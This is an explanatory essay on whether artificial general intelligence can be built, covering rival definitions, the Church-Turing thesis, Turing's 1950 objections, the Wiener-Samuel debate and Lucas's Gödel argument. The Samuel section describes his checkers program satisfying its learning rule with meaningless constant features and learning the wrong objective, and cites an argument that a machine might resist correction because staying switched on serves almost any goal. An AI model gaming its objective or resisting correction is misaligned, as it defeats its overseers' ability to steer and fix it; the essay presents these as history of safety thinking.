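# Can artificial general intelligence be built? The impossibility arguments and their effect on AI safety

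## What AGI means, and five ways a thing can be impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, at about their level or above. Since 1950, philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have argued that nobody can build such a machine, or that it is too far off to matter. Others have answered that the human brain already shows it can be done. The dispute affects AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of that field concerns machines at or above human ability, and anyone who thinks such machines are impossible has little reason to work on that part of the field.

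The term "AGI" was once used only by a small group. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that these early users kept working on thinking machines through the 1990s, when anyone who talked about building them was considered "a nutcase", according to one of the group, Ben Goertzel. The term has since spread through Silicon Valley, and its meaning has become looser.

### Rival definitions

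OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet this economic standard while lacking abilities that every child has, as long as most paid work did not require them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

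*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the machine with a person. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, weight them equally, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience. Software without this ability would fall short of their standard even if it could do most accountants' work, since they set out to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

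An older definition falls somewhere between the two. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle-like tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human player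 on 96% of levels, so by that measure it learns at least as efficiently as people do. It was much more expensive than people, though. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, which at ARC Prize's rates would have paid people for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

So a system can qualify as AGI under one definition but fail, or remain undecided, under another. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and at 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither score settles whether the model outperforms people at most valuable work, since that takes evidence about jobs. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025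 to assess whether systems' ability to beat a well-educated adult on many tasks made them AGI. The systems qualified only under a definition based on task performance. They failed under definitions based on psychological testing or learning speed, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on how far machines had replaced workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but the pattern agrees with the test results.

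Some of the confusion comes from treating breadth and level of ability as the same thing. In Musser's comparison, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Someone who cares mostly about breadth can therefore say that AGI arrived several years ago, while someone who requires human-level ability in every area can say that it has not arrived. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Passing a famous test may change few minds. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that in 2025 GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and that this "barely made the news".

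### The Turing machine and the Dartmouth conjecture

Most arguments about whether AGI is possible rely on an idea from 1936. At that time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations with pencil and paper, following fixed rules. The English mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define exactly what such a person could calculate. He imagined a device, now called the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computation in Physical Systems*). One Turing machine, called the universal machine, can read the instructions for any other from its tape and carry them out. Nearly all modern digital computers follow this design.

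The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by a fixed step-by-step procedure. The procedure must have finitely many exact instructions, finish in finitely many steps, and require no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Other logicians defined the same notion in different terms and kept arriving at the same set of calculations, which is a large part of the evidence for the thesis. Turing regarded the arguments for it as "appeals to intuition".

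People often read more into the thesis than it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that it concerns human calculation by rote. The claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever *any machine* can calculate is a different one, which the logician Robin Gandy named Thesis M in 1980. He pointed out that it fails for some imaginary machines that obey Newton's mechanics. The thesis of 1936 therefore does not show that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, which would take a further premise about brains. Nor does it show that a computer could not. Turing proved that there are numbers no Turing machine can compute, and such numbers must exist because there are more real numbers than programs. But this limit distinguishes machines from people only if people can compute numbers that Turing machines cannot.

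The further premise appeared in the document that gave the field its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funds for a two-month, ten-man study in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough to build a machine that simulates it. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever still cite this as the field's founding vision.

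The Dartmouth proposal gave no proof of its conjecture, and the conjecture is stronger than AGI requires. A machine might be intelligent even if nobody could describe its intelligence precisely, just as people were intelligent long before psychology existed. Showing that some human skill can't be described exactly would undermine the Dartmouth conjecture, and perhaps the methods that grew out of it, but it wouldn't show that no machine can have the skill.

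### The brain as existence proof

The simplest argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain and needs no theory of computation. People have general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them the only existing example of it. Their intelligence depends on the brain, a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow at least one arrangement of matter to do what AGI would have to do. Natural processes assembled the brain from ordinary materials, and no known law prevents other processes from producing the same result.

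A critic can reject the argument's second step by claiming that the mind is something beyond the brain, or that intelligence belongs to a whole living body in its surroundings rather than to one organ. The first objection is incompatible with the view that thinking is a physical process. The argument can be extended to meet the second, since bodies and surroundings are physical too, but much more would then have to be copied.

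The argument shows only that a generally intelligent physical object can exist. It does not show that a digital computer could be one, or how to make one. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but not how to build a reactor. Even if something is physically possible, building it depends on whether people can find a workable design and pay for it. McCarthy and colleagues recognised this in 1955, when they wrote that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs" and not the capacity of the machines. Some of the most determined sceptics also distinguish between what is physically possible and what people can build. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call AGI "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, yet they agree that the brain is wholly physical. They claim that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical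 model of it.

### Five kinds of "cannot", and a "not yet"

The strongest kind of impossibility claim is that logic or mathematics rules AGI out. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument for this claim in 1961, in a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. It starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a statement it cannot prove. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Lucas held that we can see that the unprovable statement is true. He took every machine to be a formal system in physical form, and concluded that minds are not machines. If an argument of this type is sound, no later invention can overturn it. But its defenders have to explain how the brain can be a physical thing without being a machine in the relevant sense.

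Physics might forbid AGI, as relativity forbids travel faster than light. A total ban is hard to believe, because brains exist. Their existence doesn't rule out the narrower claim that the brain uses some physical process no digital computer can reproduce. Anyone who believes this rejects Thesis M, or something close to it, but can still accept everything Church and Turing said. Discovering such a process would rule out AGI on ordinary computers, but not on some other device that used the same process.

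A task can also be possible but intractable, meaning that the computing time it needs grows too fast with the size of the problem for any computer to finish. The standard way to check whether a logical formula is always true is to write out a table with one row for every combination of true and false values of its variables. Each new variable doubles the number of rows. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and 300 need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof of intractability has to cover every possible method, not just this one, and it has to concern the right problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) finds that a claimed proof of the intractability of AGI through learning concerns the wrong problem, because it relies on data of an arbitrary kind and human behaviour need not be arbitrary.

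A much more common claim is that present methods will not produce AGI. ARC Prize (2025) said in December that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". This claim is about a particular moment, so it can go out of date quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* show OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scoring 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 and GPT-6 scoring 99.95% in early September. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%. These scores show that a shortfall in today's systems may not last long. They do not quite refute the 2025 claim, since the newer models may well contain new ideas and ARC Prize still does not call them AGI.

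Finally, some critics think AGI is too poorly defined to be called possible or impossible. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one who calls it "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes this complaint. It replaces "A is an AGI" with AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), in which the agent A qualifies only relative to a range of tasks 𝒯, a weighting μ of those tasks, a way Π of scoring performance and a resource budget B. A slight change in the weighting can reverse the verdict. This is a good objection to claims about general intelligence in the absolute. But nobody concludes from the same mathematics that human intelligence is an incoherent idea, and the objection has less force against a definition that names its tasks, as "what people can do" roughly does.

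The view that AGI is too distant to matter is not a claim of impossibility, but it has often had the same effect. A poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project, distinguished the two views. Müller and Bostrom report that respondents were asked when machines would at the earliest be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 answered "never" and 50 answered "more than 50 years". Those are very different beliefs, but either one made it easy to leave the subject to somebody else. The number answering "never" also depended on the wording, since only 14% chose it when asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Perhaps "every aspect" made respondents think of feelings and consciousness, which AGI as usually defined does not require.

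### What each claim would mean for safety work

If a logical proof that AGI is impossible were sound, there would be no AGI to control, but safety researchers would still have to ask whether the danger from AI depended on the ability that the proof excluded. A machine that could not recognise the truth of some statement in arithmetic might still write software, run companies or design weapons better than people do. In its charter, OpenAI expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", and Aguilera Briones observes that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, does not need the term "AGI".

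If a physical barrier ruled out AGI only on digital computers, safety concerns would shift to other hardware, and someone would need to watch for attempts to build it. If building AGI were intractable, safety researchers would have more reason to work on partial and approximate systems, because a problem that nobody can solve exactly may still have approximate solutions good enough to be useful or harmful. They would also have reason to follow mathematical research on algorithms, since a better algorithm can remove a barrier that exists only because known algorithms need too much computation.

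If present methods can't produce AGI but others could, AGI is delayed by an unknown length of time. Safety techniques that depend on details of today's systems might not carry over to their successors, so some safety research should address questions that any capable machine would raise. This affects which research should come first, but it is only a weak argument against doing safety research at all.

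If the concept of AGI is incoherent, that would undermine rules and promises that rely on it. For example, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but nobody can tell when that condition holds if "AGI" has no definite meaning. Regulators and companies would do better to tie duties to particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out research unaided.

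How far away AGI is affects when safety research needs to start. If AGI were certainly fifty years away and the research needed thirty, the work could wait for twenty. But nobody has known either number, and starting too late is far worse than starting too early, which only wastes some effort. People who start too late face what the charter describes as a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

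## 1950 to 1965: "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

In 1950 only a few electronic computers existed, and Alan Turing was programming one of them in Manchester. Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and proposed replacing it with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for this, and spent much of the paper answering people who thought it could not happen.

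### Nine objections

Turing took the objections in this order:

1. Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to people and not to machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to a machine if He saw fit.
2. Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist. Turing called this the "heads in the sand" objection and thought its supporters needed consolation more than refutation.
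3. Mathematical theorems, including Gödel's, show that every machine has questions it cannot answer, to which Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of such limits.
4. A machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything does not think. By that standard, Turing said, nobody could know that anyone else thinks.
5. A machine will never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or learn from experience. Turing thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which had very little storage.
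6. A machine can only do what we order it to do. This is Lady Lovelace's objection.
7. The nervous system works with continuous quantities and a digital computer works in steps. Turing answered that a computer could come close enough for the questioner not to notice.
8. No set of rules covers everything a person should do, so people are not machines. Turing said this confused rules that people consciously follow with the laws of nature that govern their bodies.
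9. A telepathic person could beat the machine at guessing cards. Turing considered the evidence for telepathy overwhelming and this argument "quite a strong one", and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

The "heads in the sand" objection gives no reason why machines can't think, but Turing believed that it affects most people who consider the matter. It is the only one of the nine objections about the consequences of building thinking machines. In 1951, Turing wrote that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

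### Lady Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In an 1843 note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". This may well be right about the Analytical Engine, but the objection is that it holds as a law for all machines.

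Turing dealt with the description first. He agreed with Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that Lovelace's remark left open whether somebody could build equipment that learns. Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate anything, but that didn't show they couldn't. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including any that could originate something. He thought this argument had probably not occurred to her or to Babbage.

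Turing was more combative against the general law. Some people said that a machine can never do anything really new. He questioned whether many people could pass that test, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from something a teacher planted. Others said that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and explained that he was usually surprised because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. A critic could say that the surprise was Turing's own mental act and no credit to the machine, but he replied that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us.

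Turing thought the objection came from a fallacy that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

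Surprise is weak evidence of originality, though, since dice surprise people too. Turing had a better answer in his proposal for learning machines. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. Turing argued that such a machine could learn even if its rules determined everything it would ever do, because its basic rules would stay fixed and determine how other, temporary rules changed. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States.

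Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. It is odd to say that such a machine does only what we know how to order it to do. Turing mentioned the teacher's ignorance as a point in favour of machine intelligence and did not dwell on its risks, which another writer took up ten years later.

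### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with a belief he had met among the general public, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, so they had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". Wiener wanted the belief rejected "in its entirety".

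Wiener conceded that people can perhaps, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But understanding it might take years or generations, and the machine might finish its task first. Machines already worked much faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so they could escape human control without being more intelligent than anyone. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

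Wiener's main example was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted its strategy by studying the record of earlier games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He meant that the programmer loses track of how the machine reaches its conclusions, not that the machine rebels. The programmer may therefore not know that anything needs correcting, or when to use an off switch. Wiener likened this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position.

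This is dangerous because a machine pursues the goal it has, which may differ from the goal its owner had in mind. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered nuclear war. A learning machine would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. He found the same pattern in old stories about magic, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine we cannot interrupt in time, we had better check that the goal we give it is "the purpose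 which we really desire".

The argument covers only machines that people cannot stop in time. The bottle factory is a weak example, because most owners would notice the excess bottles and stop production. Nor did Wiener say how to make sure that a purpose is the right one. He also mixed in a second worry, comparing machines with slaves and writing that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. As machines improved, he wrote, the novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy of machine rule came "nearer and nearer". This sounds like a machine with a will of its own, an idea that was easier for his critics to attack than the bottle factory example.

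### Samuel's reply

The man whom the checkers program could beat was Arthur Samuel of IBM, and he answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer. A machine is no genie and has no will of its own, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. Set out in steps, his argument runs like this:

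1. Unless it malfunctions, a machine does only what its instructions determine.
2. Those instructions come from its programmer, and so do the rules by which the machine derives further instructions from them.
3. So any intention the machine seems to have is either the programmer's own or a subsidiary one that follows from the programmer's.
4. The machine therefore has no will that could oppose the programmer's.
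5. So it is no threat to people.

Two years later, Samuel (1962) stated the last step in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel's argument is an impossibility claim, but it doesn't limit what machines can be made to do, so somebody could accept all of it and still expect AGI. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, reports that Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, write programs for other machines, and even design and build more powerful ones. But Samuel held that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how. This limit is close to a logical one, because it follows from what he took a machine to be.

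Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues accepted the second view. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the leading AI researchers, told Burck that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, with genes for a program and a lifetime of inputs. But Wiener did not need to take a side on free will, because the bottle factory in his example has no will.

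### The checkers program as a test

Samuel's own program is a good place to test his argument, because he had published an unusually frank account of it. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained in 1959 how it chose its moves. The program looked at least three moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score:

score = piece advantage + w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>16</sub>f<sub>16</sub>

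Each f measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is that feature's weight. The program then worked backwards through the possible moves, assuming it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

In the version that learned by generalising, the program set its own weights. After each move it compared the score it had given a position earlier with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the earlier score was too low, features that had counted in the position's favour gained weight, and features that had counted against it lost some. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those that proved least useful. It played against a second copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and when the learning copy won, the fixed copy took on its weights. Samuel started the program with 16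 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and by the end people were calling the program "a better-than-average player".

Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who programmed it. He had supplied the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights were, in his words, "unknown and unspecified". Every weight followed from his instructions and the games played, so in one sense nothing came out that he had not put in. But he had not chosen the weights and could not have known them beforehand. Samuel's argument relies on both senses of "put in". The program's behaviour followed from its instructions, but this does not mean that the programmer knew or intended that behaviour, and he would be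 in control only if he did.

Even the true version is incomplete, because the weights also depended on the opponents' play, including mistakes that no programmer had put in. Samuel found that in the first series of tests, bad play by an opponent frequently misled the program, and he had to change the learning rule to reduce the effect.

The paper also contains a small, harmless example of what worried Wiener. The program could not learn for itself that having more pieces is good, so Samuel had to fix the sign of the piece-advantage term. If he reversed the sign, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and could then learn only to play "a better and better give-away game". It would have the wrong objective, and learning would make the result worse, because the program would become more skilful at something its author didn't want.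 This would happen even though nothing had malfunctioned and the machine has no will and resists nobody.

Samuel also noticed subtler cases. The learning rule rewarded weights that made the score of a position agree with the score found by looking ahead. He pointed out in a footnote that a program could achieve this by using features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. The scores would then agree perfectly but would not measure who was winning. He prevented this by forcing the program to include piece advantage. In another version, which memorised positions, a program with two kings against one would find that every available move still led to a winning position, so it had no reason to choose the move that finished the game. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every move of delay. He called the missing ingredient a "sense of direction", and several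 of his early attempts at learning failed without it.

Samuel had already shown that a programmer can specify one thing and want another. In his reply to Wiener, he obscured this difference by describing the machine's intentions as the programmer's "as specified in advance". He also allowed for subsidiary intentions, which add to the problem because they inherit any mistake in the original specification. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes a later argument that staying switched on is a useful subsidiary aim for almost any goal. If so, a machine could resist even correction without having a separate will.

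Samuel's best defence is that he found all these faults and fixed them. A machine without a will doesn't hide its errors, and a programmer who sees one can change a sign. This is a fair point about checkers, where Samuel could watch the games, a loss did no harm, and he could always start again. Wiener was writing about cases where those conditions don't hold. Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him even supports Wiener's point about speed. By 1964 it was winning consistently, and he told Burck that it used no techniques unknown to people and won because it could make an analysis in a few seconds that would take a man years.

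### What Samuel said later

In the same article, Burck reports Samuel's argument that people would stay in charge because instructing a machine takes a higher order of intelligence than the machine displays. As the originator, man "will necessarily be on top". The checkers program also poses a problem for this view, since Samuel had written in 1959 that he had tried and failed to define some of the concepts expert players used, and the program improved without them.

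He acknowledged an apparent exception, which was that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Samuel put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. This makes an independent machine extremely unlikely, but no longer impossible by its nature. Burck supported this by estimating that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10 billion.

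In comments drafted in March 1981, Samuel (1981) contrasted one of Wiener's earlier papers, a fairly cheerful one about automatic machinery, with what he called Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". This was a reasonable verdict on the previous twenty years, in which computers had done a lot of good and no great harm. But that record did not test Wiener's warning, because few machines in 1981 learned from experience, and hardly any ran something important faster than people could follow.

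The drafts' concessions are more interesting. In the earlier paper, Samuel had taken comfort in the computer being smaller and less complex than the brain, but he now said that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap. He expected computers to move into many of the domains that Wiener had thought closed to them, and said that Wiener's obsession would have been even greater had he foreseen this. He also quoted, with approval, Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel accepted this statement, which is very nearly Wiener's warning of 1960, yet still complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was right that people were to blame, but a badly chosen objective does the same damage whoever is at fault.

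### Good's intelligence explosion

Samuel assumed that human understanding would always have to come first, but the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, thought this would be necessary only once. In 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good suggested that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its name and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

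"Unquestionably" is too strong. The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but it doesn't guarantee that each improvement makes the next one possible at the same rate. Turing had used an atomic pile to make a similar distinction about ideas. Below a critical size, a neutron that enters the pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, and above it the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Suppose that each improvement to a machine leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. The total from one initial improvement is then

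1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + …

If k is 0.5, the total is 2, and if k is 0.9, it is 10. The total grows without limit only when k is 1 or more. Good's argument gives a reason to think that k is above zero, but not that it reaches 1. Even a modest k would matter, because the starting machine is already far more capable than any human designer. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers was still sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

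In his best-known sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought people needed the machine, and he expected it to explain how to control it.

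People can rely on the machine's advice about control only if it is already docile, so they must solve at least part of the problem before they can ask. Docility might not be enough either, since the magic in Wiener's stories is obedient and grants wishes to the letter. Good's argument makes Wiener's concern more pressing, because a mistake in the first machine's objective could pass to every machine it designed, at a speed set by the machines. But Good held that designing the first one would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, and he went on to present a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory.

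### What came of the warnings

Very little research followed. Wiener returned to the social effects of automation in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he treated the unemployment it caused as no longer conjecture. In 1962 the engineer David L. Johnson and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler warned in *Science* that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any decision. Burck thought they had a valid point and mentioned that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed. But he objected that the warnings came from "supposition and extrapolation" instead of experience. He also found it reassuring that anyone had given them, since he reasoned that people who had been warned were unlikely to overlook the message.

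The psychologist Ulric Neisser started from the same premise as Samuel but drew the opposite lesson. He told Burck that a human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, but a computer can be relied on only in situations that its programmer anticipated. If nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, then it lacks whatever the programmer forgot, which is a reason to be careful about letting machines make military or moral decisions.

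It would be unfair to blame Samuel for the silence. Nobody has shown that his reply changed many minds, and people had ordinary reasons to work on other things, including that the best learning machine of the day only played checkers. But because Samuel had built that machine, his argument gave people who wanted to ignore Wiener a respectable reason to do so. Burden describes nearly all thought about human-level AI and its control before 2000 as "extremely speculative", and dates the start of formal work to the decade after that, some forty years after Wiener's article.

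## 1961 to 1996: the argument from Gödel's theorem

Samuel's argument set no limit on what people could build a machine to do. A year later, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) cited Gödel's 1931 theorem as proof that there is one thing no machine will ever do. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had argued much the same in 1956, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the idea in widely read books in 1989 and 1994. Whether the argument works depends on exactly what Gödel proved.

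### A sentence that F cannot prove

Let F be a formal system with the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By the ordinary rules of logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if F is consistent, there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct one. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, sketches the method, which runs roughly like this:

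1. Give every formula a number. If "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, then "0 = 0" can have the number 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can have a number too.
2. Turn "is a proof of" into arithmetic. Checking a proof in F is mechanical, so there is a relation between numbers, B(x, y), that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof of formula number y. F can express this relation and verify any particular case of it.
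3. Make a formula refer to itself. Consider the formula "F has no proof of the result of putting y into the blank in formula number y", where y is the blank. This formula has its own number, k. Now put k into the blank. The new sentence, G(F), means that F has no proof of the result of putting k into formula number k. But that result is G(F).
4. Ask whether F can prove G(F). If it could, the proof would have a number, and by checking that number F could also prove that G(F) has a proof, which is the negation of G(F). F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent it cannot prove G(F), and since this is exactly what G(F) means, G(F) is true.

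The reasoning in the fourth step is itself arithmetic and can be carried out within F, so F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible for a consistent system. Therefore, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it causes most of the problems with Lucas's argument.

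A stronger system can often prove what a weaker one cannot. Koellner (2018) gives an example in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, can prove that standard arithmetic is consistent. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and so on.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper, as he recalled in a retrospect also called *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, and wanted to show that minds are not Turing machines. His argument has six steps:

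1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. With enough time and paper, somebody could write down everything it does as proofs in a formal system.
2. Suppose that a person's mind is a machine, and call its formal system F.
3. F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, so it cannot prove G(F).
4. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
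5. The person can therefore do something that F cannot, so the person's mind is not F.
6. The same goes for any other machine, so the mind is not a machine at all.

Lucas described this as a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, the new machine has its own Gödel sentence. The mechanist might instead program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. But a finite rule must generate these additions, and Lucas replied that a mind can take the rule into account and find a sentence that the enlarged machine cannot prove.

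Turing had already considered an objection of this kind. He knew that for any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, he could describe a second machine and ask the first, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes'?", and the first would either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing admitted that this gives people a feeling of superiority, but thought they should not make much of it. People often give wrong answers themselves, and each success is a "petty triumph" over one machine, because another machine might get the answer right.

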